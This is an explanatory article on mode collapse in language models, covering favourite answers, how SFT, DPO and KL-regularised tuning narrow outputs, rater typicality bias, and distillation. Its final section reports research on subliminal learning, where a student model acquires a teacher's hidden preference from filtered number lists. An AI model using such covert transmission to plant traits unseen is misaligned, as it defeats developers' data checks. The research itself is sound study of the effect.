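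A model's favourite answers, and how consistently it repeats them, can change considerably after pretraining. DeepSeek V3-0324 and v3.2 descend from the same base model, although v3.2 also had further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. Their most frequent answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while v3.2 did so in 7.

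Fine-tuning data also affects how much variety a model loses. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much OLMo 3's replies differed in meaning on 15 tasks. SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity in a version whose SFT data came from two other models. Another version started from that one and trained on data from more sources. After SFT, its diversity was only 38% below the base model's, though DPO then removed a further 23 percentage points.

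Versions that skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, so reinforcement learning does not necessarily narrow a model's answers. But these versions may have stayed varied because the training changed them little. They got 49% to 61% of school maths problems right, compared with 56% for the base model.

### From many distributions to one

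If a base model has several preferences, fine-tuning might work by selecting one of them. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West tested this on 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or choosing a random prime below 50. They wrote 100 openings for the reply, such as "*drum roll* Your lucky number is:" and "According to my calculations, the number is". For the base model and each later stage of Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, they collected 2,000 valid answers per opening, which gave them up to 100 distributions per task.

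The base models' distributions varied widely with the opening. When asked for a digit, a model might favour 7 after one opening and 1 after another. After SFT, the opening hardly mattered, and all the distributions closely resembled one that the base model had already produced. Samanta and colleagues call that distribution the seed and the change "nucleation", after the way a liquid crystallises around a seed crystal.

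In the later stages, which the researchers call "settling", the model concentrated on the seed's most likely answers. To measure this, they took the smallest set of answers that held 90% of the seed's probability and tracked how much probability the model gave that set at each stage. By the end of training, the set's probability had risen to about 1.43 times the base level in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tülu 3.

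Samanta and colleagues identified each seed only after SFT, by searching the base distributions for the closest match to the result. With 100 candidates, a fairly close match is less surprising than it sounds, and predicting the seed in advance remains an open problem. They also found that a seed from one family's base model could match the other family after SFT, which suggests that the two families share preferences from pretraining. But the Allen Institute for AI developed both, so similar fine-tuning data could also have contributed.

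The method worked less well when there were many possible answers. For colours and one-word metaphors about time, which are closer to "Pick a word", none of the 100 openings recovered a suitable seed. Answers still became concentrated later, so the researchers could confirm that the models settled on favourites in these tasks, but not where the favourites came from.

Ansari found that a base model's answers to one prompt poorly predict its favourite after tuning. Only three of 15 pairs of base and tuned models had the same favourite integer between 1 and 30. Google's gemma-3-4b almost always answers 17 after tuning, but its base model gave 17 a probability of 0.031, slightly below the 0.033 expected if all 30 integers were equally likely. This doesn't contradict the seed account, because the base model might have preferred 17 if given a different prompt.

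With fewer options, the favourites are easier to trace back to pretraining. For numbers between 1 and 10, 7 was the most likely answer in 11 of 16 tests of base models and 28 of 33 tests of tuned ones. For numbers between 1 and 5, 3 was the most likely answer in 13 of 16 tests of base models and 30 of 33 tests of tuned ones. Some shared favourites therefore seem to come from pretraining, and others to emerge only during fine-tuning.

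### Are the favourites just common words?

If models learn their favourite answers in pretraining, they do not seem to do so simply by repeating the words they have seen most often. Parikh compared models' answers with a database of word frequencies drawn from several large collections of text. The most common answer was also the most frequent word among all the answers given in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common in text as "carrot", but only 4 of 828 answers for a vegetable were "potato". "Serendipity" ranks 113th by frequency among the 122 words that models gave in response to "Pick a word".

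Frequency has some influence. More frequent words tended to be more common answers in 82 of the 95 categories where Parikh could compare word frequency with answer share, though the average correlation was only 0.30. But frequency cannot explain why one answer dominates. If models drew from the same set of answers in proportion to word frequency, the census's top answer would have a 12% share on average, but its actual share was 63%. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues likewise found that frequency alone in the pretraining text could not predict which metaphors would converge.

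These results rule out overall frequency, but not frequency in specific contexts. People may write "potato" more often than "carrot" in recipes, but still write "carrot" when they need an example of a vegetable. A model trained to predict text could learn both patterns.

### Human habits in the training text

People's choice of numbers is the best-studied habit of this kind. In 1976 the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka reported asking 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. When they pooled the answers with those of three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people had chosen 7, nearly three times the 10% expected from an even split. The psychologist Chris French uses this habit in a mock demonstration of mind-reading. In *The Psychology of the Psychic*, he explains that about a third of a large audience will think of seven.

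Further experiments by Kubovy and Psotka, described in the newsletter The Ruffian, suggest that the appeal of 7 depends on the other options. When people chose a number from 6 to 15, only about 17% picked 7. The share was similar when the experimenter asked for a number from 0 to 9 and casually added "like 7". Among numbers in the twenties, 27 was as popular as 7 had been among the single digits, but only about 15% of people chose 77 when asked for a number in the seventies.

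Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people look for an answer that will seem spontaneous. The numbers at the ends and in the middle seem too obvious, and even numbers and multiples of 3 belong to familiar groups, which leaves 7. Culture may also influence the choice. *Special Number or a Mere Numerical Array?* found the same preference among Japanese participants, for whom 7 is a lucky number.

The preference applies to single choices. Towse, Loetscher and Brugger (2014), in *Not all numbers are equal*, analysed long sequences in which 134 adults tried to produce random numbers from 1 to 10. The adults slightly favoured the lower half of the range, particularly 1, 2 and 3.

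*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) cites a survey by the YouTube channel Veritasium of 200,000 people choosing numbers up to 100. They tended to choose numbers containing a 7, such as 7, 37, 73 and 77, and were least likely to choose multiples of 10. Magicians also rely on people choosing 37. In a version that the computer science magazine cs4fn describes, the magician asks for a two-digit number with two different odd digits, and most people say 37. But only 20 numbers meet those conditions, so the trick reveals little about what people choose freely.

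Language models exaggerate the human preference for 7. In a test reported by The Ruffian, the consultancy Springboards asked three chatbots 100 times each for a random number between 1 and 10. GPT answered 7 in 92 cases, Claude in 90 and Gemini in all 100. Human-written text could explain why the models favour 7, but people choose it less than a third of the time, so copying human choices in proportion would not produce shares of 90% or more.

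The match is weaker for larger ranges. Between 1 and 100, the most common favourite among Ansari's tuned models was 42, which led in 13 of 33 tests, while 73 led in 6 and 37 in one. The models avoid round numbers, as people do, but only after tuning. Base models gave multiples of 10 about 92% of the probability they would have if every number were equally likely, and tuned models gave them almost none. The models may have learned this habit from fine-tuning examples, or the base models may have already learned it from human text but not shown it in response to Ansari's prompt.

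A similar habit might lie behind "serendipity". It is a rare word that people know, and it might look more like a free choice than "house" or "water". Chatbots make other choices like this. In *The Knight and the Seven of Hearts*, Shahade (2026) asked ChatGPT and Claude ten times each to name a chess piece, and both named the knight every time. But the category norms Parikh used have no equivalent of "Pick a word", so we can't tell from them whether people favour "serendipity" too.

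## How does preference tuning narrow a model to one answer?

Preference tuning can make "serendipity" a near-certain answer even if the model only slightly favoured it before tuning, because the usual training objective turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability.

### The objective and its optimum

Suppose a developer gives every possible reply y to a prompt a reward r(y), and trains the model only to earn the highest average reward. The best strategy is to give the top-scoring reply every time, since any other reply lowers the average. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The developer scores each reply separately, so varying the answers between conversations doesn't raise the average.

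To limit the collapse, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, E[r(y)] is its average reward, and π_ref is the starting model, usually the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over replies drawn from π. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as π gives more replies that π_ref would rarely give. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

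The distribution that maximises this objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one step. Putting both terms of the objective inside a single average gives

J(π) = −β · E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β] = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z

The divergence from π* is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so J is highest at π*. RLHF and DPO both move a model towards π*, and DPO does this by training on a rearranged form of the formula.

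When comparing two replies, Z cancels out:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If the starting model gives two words equally often and their rewards differ by 0.5, a penalty strength β of 0.1 makes the better-rewarded word exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as the other. β works much like temperature in sampling, except that it divides rewards instead of logits.

| β | Odds for a reward gap of 0.5 | Share of the better-rewarded word |
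|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% |

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that it does, because every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but the probability can be very small. The losing word in the example keeps 0.7%, so someone who asked eight times, as Parikh did in the census, would have a 95% chance of never seeing it. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising average reward pushes a model towards collapse and the penalty only opposes that pressure, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully.

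### When the optimum has only one peak

People often attribute mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL, the version above, is said to settle on one peak of a distribution, while forward KL, which swaps the two models, is said to cover all of them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this intuition comes from fitting simple curves. A single bell curve cannot match a distribution with two peaks, so the direction determines which compromise fits best. A language model is flexible enough to match both peaks, so collapse depends instead on whether the optimal distribution has more than one.

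They find that under common settings, even unlimited computing power and perfect training would often produce a model with one dominant answer. With β at 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes one of two answers that started out equally likely more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. This ratio applies at the objective's optimum, and real training usually stops well short of that, so it doesn't describe a finished model.

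When two answers earn the same reward, however, the exponential equals 1 and their ratio stays as it was in the starting model. This is usually the case for correct answers in mathematics training, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. It could also apply to "Pick a word", since any word is a valid reply. If "serendipity", "ephemeral" and "lantern" start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they stay in those proportions whatever the value of β. Training can remove invalid replies, but it never makes a rare valid answer more common relative to a popular one. Equal rewards therefore lead to a single dominant answer only if the starting model already had one.

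A rarer answer can overtake a more common one if its reward is higher by more than β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities. If a word starts out ten times less likely and β is 0.1, its reward must be higher by more than 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. Preference tuning can therefore replace a favourite as well as strengthen it, and a weaker penalty (a smaller β) makes replacement easier.

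Training can also end up narrower than the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. They repeated the training with several penalty strengths and random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most of these ended on 1, which the model already favoured, but some ended on 2. The optimum cannot explain the runs that ended on 2, because with equal rewards it never favours the answer that was less likely at the start. Chance is a plausible reason. The model learns only from the answers it samples, so an early streak of 2s could make 2 more and more likely until the 1s disappear.

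The effect was much weaker on ordinary chat requests. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward model on requests from WildChat, using two standard reinforcement learning methods. The average number of functionally different replies went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other; both changes were within the margin of error. A vector-based measure of variety fell by about 12%. So reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model sharply, even when its objective favors narrowing.

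### Do raters prefer the familiar answer?

If every word earned the same reward, preference tuning would not change how often the model chose each one. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that equally good answers might earn different rewards because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. The paper calls this typicality bias and draws on older psychological findings, such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things simply because they have met them before.

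They model the bias by splitting the reward into two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

The first part is how good the reply really is. The second uses the starting model's own probability as a stand-in for familiarity, since that model learned to predict a huge amount of human text. The weight α measures how much raters care about familiarity. (There is also a noise term, but it is the same for every reply to a prompt and so cancels out.)

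Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β) · π_ref(y)^(α/β) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, the middle factor is the same for all of them, and only the power of π_ref remains. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the power is 4. For the three words above:

| Word | Starting probability | Fourth power | Probability after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
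| serendipity | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.87 |
| ephemeral | 0.3 | 0.0081 | 0.11 |
| lantern | 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.02 |

The chance that the model gives the same answer in two separate conversations rises from 38% to 76%. Among these answers, training has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25, but the change is built into the model, so a user who samples at temperature 1 still gets the narrow distribution.

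*Verbalized Sampling* draws its evidence from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and calculated each reply's probability under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. Raters tended to consider the more probable reply more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, both with a standard error of about 0.07. When the gap between the replies' log probabilities was one standard deviation larger, the odds that raters favoured the more probable reply were 42% to 47% higher. The estimates of α fell only to 0.46 and 0.49 when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

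They also tested five smaller base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred reply a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The margin of error is about two percentage points, so the weakest result could be chance, but most were clearly above 50%. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had chosen the better replies, so a preference for probable text is not limited to human raters.

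There are two reasons for caution. First, one reply can be more helpful than another without being more correct, for example because it is clearer or more complete. If base models also find such replies more probable, some of the measured bias is a preference for better writing.

The other is that the size of the effect doesn't carry over directly to single words. The researchers estimated α from the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power would be 6.7 for a one-token answer but only about 1.03 for a 200-token reply, because averaging divides the part of the power above 1 by the number of tokens. HelpSteer's raters judged replies to ordinary requests, so their ratings don't measure how strongly people would prefer a familiar word to an unfamiliar one.

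A small poetry contest is more direct evidence that raters don't reward originality. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had a base version of Llama 3.1 70B and two tuned versions write four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People then compared pairs of poems and chose the more original, the more pleasant or the one they preferred. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics but the most pleasant on none. Preference rankings had an average correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. These correlations are rough because there were only 15 poems per topic, but they give little reason to expect that training on such preferences would make a model's poems more original.

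### From repetition to agreement

Raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 exaggerates the differences between answers but never changes their order. Typicality bias, as Zhang and colleagues model it, therefore makes each model repeat the answer that was most likely before tuning. Separate models then agree only if they started with the same most likely answer.

Suppose one model starts with probabilities of 0.5 for "serendipity", 0.3 for "ephemeral" and 0.2 for "lantern", and another starts with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. "Serendipity" is the most likely word for both, and their answers match 37% of the time. If tuning raises both distributions to the fourth power and renormalises them, the answers match 75% of the time. If the second model had instead started with 0.5 for "lantern", 0.3 for "ephemeral" and 0.2 for "serendipity", the match rate would have fallen from 29% to 5%, even though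 each model would have become far more likely to repeat the same word across conversations.

The same holds for collapse through chance, as in the runs with 1 and 2. If the answers start out equally likely, separate models can easily settle on different ones, but if one answer starts out more likely in every model, each model is more likely to settle on that one. Preference tuning would therefore turn the partial agreement that Parikh found among base models into much stronger agreement, but would push models further apart where their most likely answers differ.

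However, raters judge familiarity by their own sense of it, not by a model's probabilities, and raters at different companies may largely share that sense. Suppose the reward depends on the raters' familiarity with the three words, in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α/β is again 3. Training then multiplies each model's starting probabilities by the cube of the raters' figures. The model that began with "lantern" at 0.5 ends with "serendipity" at 0.67, and the two models match in 61% of pairs instead of 5%.

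Preference tuning could therefore strengthen existing agreement between models, and could also create agreement if the raters have the same taste. The HelpSteer results are compatible with this, since base models from two companies predicted the same people's ratings about equally well. Companies that train on the same public preference data could also end up with similar rewards.

"Serendipity" is not a clear example of either process. It was the most common word OLMo 3.1 32B gave after SFT, so sharpening should have made it even more common. Instead, its share halved during DPO. Either the reward favoured other words or DPO changed the answer indirectly, through training on unrelated requests.

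### Which stage of training narrows the answers?

The suspicion that preference tuning causes mode collapse dates from 2022, when the pseudonymous researcher janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse* on the forum LessWrong. Janus described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 repeatedly gave nearly the same answers to open-ended questions, and blamed RLHF. Janus later added a correction saying that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. It had used supervised fine-tuning, partly on the model outputs that human labellers had rated most highly, so human preferences still shaped the training data.

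In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, first released in 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF helped models generalise but made their outputs less varied. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the loss of variety appeared both among replies to the same prompt and across replies to different prompts.

Later studies compared models after each stage of fine-tuning. West and Potts used Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions of it: three from successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe, and Meta's Llama-Instruct. They asked each for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base model already gave 7 most often, but all the tuned versions favoured it far more strongly, the SFT version least and Llama-Instruct most. The tuned versions' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from a uniform distribution as the base model's.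 Models with 70 billion parameters were further from uniform than those with 8 billion.

The preference for 7 largely disappeared when the models wrote ten numbers in one reply, but the lists still weren't random. A random list of ten such numbers most often contains three repeats. The base models' lists did too, but the tuned models' lists most often contained none. People also include too few repeats when they try to imitate randomness.

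West and Potts also had the models play two games in which predictable players do worse. In rock, paper, scissors, the opponent could see the model's probabilities and play the move that beat its most likely choice. In hide-and-seek, the opponent searched the model's most likely hiding place. The score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so a perfectly random player would score 0 in the first game and 71.4 in the second.

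In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Liu grouped answers with similar wording and counted the questions for which all ten fell into one group. This happened for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the tuned version. To find out which stage of tuning was responsible, Liu compared successive versions of Zephyr, a model tuned from Mistral 7B, and concluded that DPO, not SFT, was the cause.

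Karouzos and colleagues reached a different conclusion with OLMo 3. SFT accounted for nearly all the loss of variety in Think, the version trained on two other models' reasoning, but DPO contributed much more in Instruct, the version with broader data.

| Study | Models | Measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West and Potts | Llama 3.1 70B and Tülu 3 | Rock, paper, scissors score | −15.0 | −21.3 | −34.0 |
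| West and Potts | Llama 3.1 70B and Tülu 3 | Hide-and-seek score | 51.0 | 6.2 | −30.2 |
| Liu | Mistral 7B and Zephyr | Questions with one group of answers | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | OLMo 3 Think | Variety in meaning, relative to base | 100% | 38% | 34% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | OLMo 3 Instruct | Variety in meaning, relative to base | 100% | 62% | 39% |

Whether SFT or DPO does more damage can depend on the task, even for the same models. SFT did more in hide-and-seek, but DPO did more in rock, paper, scissors. The smaller Llama models showed the same pattern.

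Liu's evidence against SFT as a cause is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The increase was 1.5 percentage points during SFT and 2.5 during DPO, so SFT accounted for more than a third of a small total. The entropy of the next-token distribution also fell during both stages, from 1.70 bits to 1.52 during SFT and then to 1.12 during DPO. The figure for Tülu 3 after DPO and reinforcement learning was only 0.5%, so the effect depends heavily on the training recipe. TruthfulQA is also an awkward test of mode collapse, because a model that can answer a question correctly should give the same answer every time.

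Data can explain much of the disagreement. SFT trains a model to imitate its examples, so how varied its answers are depends largely on how varied the examples are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT has no built-in tendency towards mode collapse. Depending on the model and the dataset, the model's answers can even be more varied than the examples. DPO can only remove variety that SFT has left. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had so little effect on Think because the preferred and rejected replies were already close to the model's usual answer, which left little to change.

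The two OLMo versions also ended with almost the same amount of variety. After a final stage of reinforcement learning, Think retained 38% of the base model's variety and Instruct 34%. The training data seem to determine when variety disappears more than how much remains. The final stage used no KL penalty, yet Think's variety rose slightly during it, by 4% of the base level. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the penalty limits collapse, although the change was small and Think had little variety left to lose.

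Some of the variety was lost because good training removes wrong answers, and a base model that often gets problems wrong produces many different ones. To separate out this effect, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among only the correct replies on six tasks with checkable answers. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss of variety remained, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics and less than 10% on one coding test. Almost any word is a correct reply to "Pick a word", so removing errors cannot explain why a tuned model gives so few different words.

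Stories showed a similar trade-off between quality and variety. The base model's 16 stories per prompt were as varied as about 6.9 completely different ones, while the tuned models' were as varied as about 2.6. But when another language model compared stories in pairs, it chose the tuned models' over the base model's more than 97% of the time. These comparisons couldn't account for variety because the judge saw only one story from each model at a time.

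Step-by-step reasoning might also narrow a model's answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the Think models answer with an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell by up to 32%, but variety hardly recovered, so most of the narrowing must come from the model's weights. Reasoning can still affect which answer a model gives. When Parikh turned it off in 25 models that allowed this, their average surprisal rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits, and 22 of the 25 gave less conventional answers.

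### Two DeepSeek models with one base

Later training can also make a model's answers more varied. Two DeepSeek models share a base, but V3-0324 gives fairly conventional answers, with a surprisal of 1.61 bits, while v3.2 has a surprisal of 3.23 bits. V3.2 sometimes names Esperanto or Swahili as a language, the Charleston as a dance and crimson as a colour.

Parikh checked whether v3.2 had different favourites or sampled from a wider distribution. At a requested temperature of 0, the gap between the two models shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55. About two thirds of the gap therefore came from less likely answers that v3.2 gives only when it samples, and the rest from different favourites. The gap also appeared when Parikh ran some of the categories with both models on the same host for an earlier version of the census, so different hosting companies don't explain it.

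The difference must come from training after the shared base, but not necessarily from preference tuning. v3.2 had both further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, and the census can't separate their effects. V3-0324 had also been trained on output from R1, a DeepSeek reasoning model. That could have made its answers less varied, but v3.2's training history also includes machine-written reasoning, and its answers are still among the most varied in the census.

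## Do models pick up favourite words from one another?

DeepSeek trained V3-0324 partly on answers from R1, another of its models. Researchers call this distillation. A student model learns from a teacher model's output and can pick up the teacher's favourite words along with its skills.

Habits can also spread without any such plan. Developers reuse public datasets that contain chatbot answers and collect web pages that people wrote with a chatbot, so a model may learn from a competitor's output.

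### How a student copies a favourite

The simplest form of distillation is supervised fine-tuning of a student model on a teacher model's answers. For each example, training penalises the student by −log q, where q is the probability the student gave to the teacher's answer. The average penalty is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. If the teacher answers "serendipity" 60% of the time, a student that learns perfectly will also answer it 60% of the time. If two companies separately train such students on that teacher, both students will answer "serendipity" in 36% of paired conversations. Distillation can therefore create agreement between models without making any of them more repetitive than the teacher.

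A developer can instead train the student on the teacher's next-token probabilities. Each example carries more information, because it includes the probability of every alternative. But a chatbot's visible replies don't contain those probabilities, so this method is easiest to use with a company's own models or with open ones.

People ask chatbots for stories more often than for random words. Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, examined more than 500,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from the WildChat archive and found that over a third involved fiction. A developer who trains a model on these logs is therefore training it on a lot of ChatGPT's fiction.

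### Elias the lighthouse keeper

In October 2026, news sites reported that chatbots kept writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias. One report, *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026), describes *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026), a study released in May. Hamilton and Mimno sent four models five simple requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%.

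The table shows how often four of the words occur per million words of text. The last two columns cover the stories in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and a collection of 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B | OLMo's fine-tuning stories | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 10 | 5.5 |
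| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 53 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 22 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 108 | 0.0 |

All four models often write about lighthouses, but they don't tend to use the same character name. Elias appears mainly in Gemini's stories. Claude rarely uses the name, although it titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

To find the source, Hamilton and Mimno first checked human fiction. "Elias" is about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in the novels, and it is about as rare in amateur stories from Reddit as in the novels. They then turned to OLMo 3, whose training data is public. They had a language model label samples of the pretraining text as fiction or non-fiction, then used the labels to train a fast classifier to pick out stories. In a test, about a quarter of the passages the classifier labelled as fiction were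 not fiction. All 11 words were far less common in the pretraining stories than in the generated ones.

The same classifier found 78,958 stories in the data for the later training stages. Only 3,053 of them, or about 4%, contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Most of the stories came from WildChat or datasets derived from it, but only 2.6% of those stories contained any of the words.

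The count doesn't explain why OLMo writes about lighthouses. It also overstates the number of lighthouse stories, since the 11 words include "mayor", "baker" and "librarian". For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred replies. If the rejected replies mention lighthouses just as often, DPO does little to promote the word. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that later training steers models away from the adult content and copyrighted characters in many of the other stories, leaving harmless ones about lighthouse keepers.

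The names fit the data better. Elara, Elias and Mara rank in that order of frequency both in OLMo's fine-tuning stories and in the stories OLMo writes. The two rankings would match by chance one time in six. But Elara appears in only three of 272,600 human-written Reddit stories, so most of its appearances in the fine-tuning data probably come from text that other models wrote. This makes Elara the best candidate here for a favourite that OLMo learned from another model.

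Elias Thorne now also appears in self-published books, on YouTube and on fake news sites, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*. Google users barely searched for the name before late 2025. Developers who collect newer web pages may therefore train on Elias stories without using any chatbot dataset. This could reinforce the habit, but it can't have started it, because chatbots had to write about Elias before people could publish the results.

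### "Serendipity" in OLMo's data

Parikh searched OLMo's SFT data for "serendipity" and found it in 395 of 2.15 million examples, or about one in 5,400. Some of the data teaches the model to use software tools, including an invented one that returns random words. This tool returned "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. Parikh describes the tool as model-written, so its output may reflect another model's favourite. OLMo 3.1 32B first gave the word after SFT, which is consistent with the model learning it from this data.

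This is still a correlation. The model learned from all 2.15 million examples during the same stage, and any of them could have changed its answer. SFT might also have brought out a weak preference from pretraining, and OLMo and the model behind the tool could have developed that preference separately. To establish a cause, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the "serendipity" examples and one without. Parikh proposes this experiment but has not run it.

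It is also unclear whether so few examples could have such an effect. When Fortier and colleagues implanted a food metaphor, they needed five to seven copies among about a thousand examples. "Serendipity" appears in a roughly 30 times smaller share of OLMo's data, though in far more examples, many of which may only use the word in passing. The tool's output may also matter less than it seems to, because SFT usually scores only the model's own replies and so would teach the word only where a reply repeated what the tool had returned.

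### Do related models share unusual answers?

If models inherit specific favourites, related models should share unusual answers as well as popular ones. Parikh tested this with the census by excluding the most common answer in each category. Matches on rarer answers counted for more. Each match scored −log₂ of the answer's share of all answers, which gives 2 points for a share of 25% and 6.6 for a share of 1%.

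Two models can match simply because both often avoid the standard answer, or because both tend to choose answers of similar rarity. Parikh therefore simulated models that kept these tendencies but chose at random among answers of roughly similar popularity. On average, pairs from the same family scored 6.01 points higher than unrelated pairs, compared with 2.66 points higher in the simulations. Of the 93 models with a relative in the census, 56 were most similar to a relative, compared with an average of 43 in the simulations (standard deviation 2.2).

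Once Parikh accounted for both tendencies, none of the 5,460 possible pairs of models had significantly more in common than expected. Two models share few rare answers across 96 categories, so a test of a single pair could easily miss a real connection. The family result is more reliable because it combines many pairs.

But the result doesn't show that the models copied from one another, because members of a family may share pretraining text, fine-tuning examples, human raters or a base model, as well as any distilled answers. It also doesn't explain why models from different companies agree.

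Closely related models can also have quite different favourites. In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith asked five Claude models for random names tens of thousands of times. Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" in all 100 replies to the simplest request for a male name. The most common female name was Sophie for Haiku 4.5 and Lorraine for Opus 4.6. Smith concludes that the models did not inherit their preferences from a common training signal. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because Marcus was also Sonnet 4.5's favourite male name when the request was simple. Still, if Anthropic's models do inherit favourites from one another, later training often replaces them.

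### Passing on a preference through numbers

A student model can even acquire a preference from data that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else and fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says cats.

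Cloud and colleagues found that this largely requires the teacher and student to share a base model. In their explanation, training one copy of a network to prefer cats shifts its weights in a particular direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. When a second copy of the original network is trained on those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction, so it also comes to prefer cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the link between a preference and the numbers is essentially arbitrary, so the same numbers would not have the same effect on a network with a different internal structure.

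Later experiments have mostly found the effect to be much weaker between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that had been told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on these sequences, a student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, but a Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals transferred between OLMo and Qwen, in both directions, and found no transfer.

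In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined what the two models need to have in common. They mainly used Pythia, a family of small research models with versions that differ in their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data. They counted a run as successful if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

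| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

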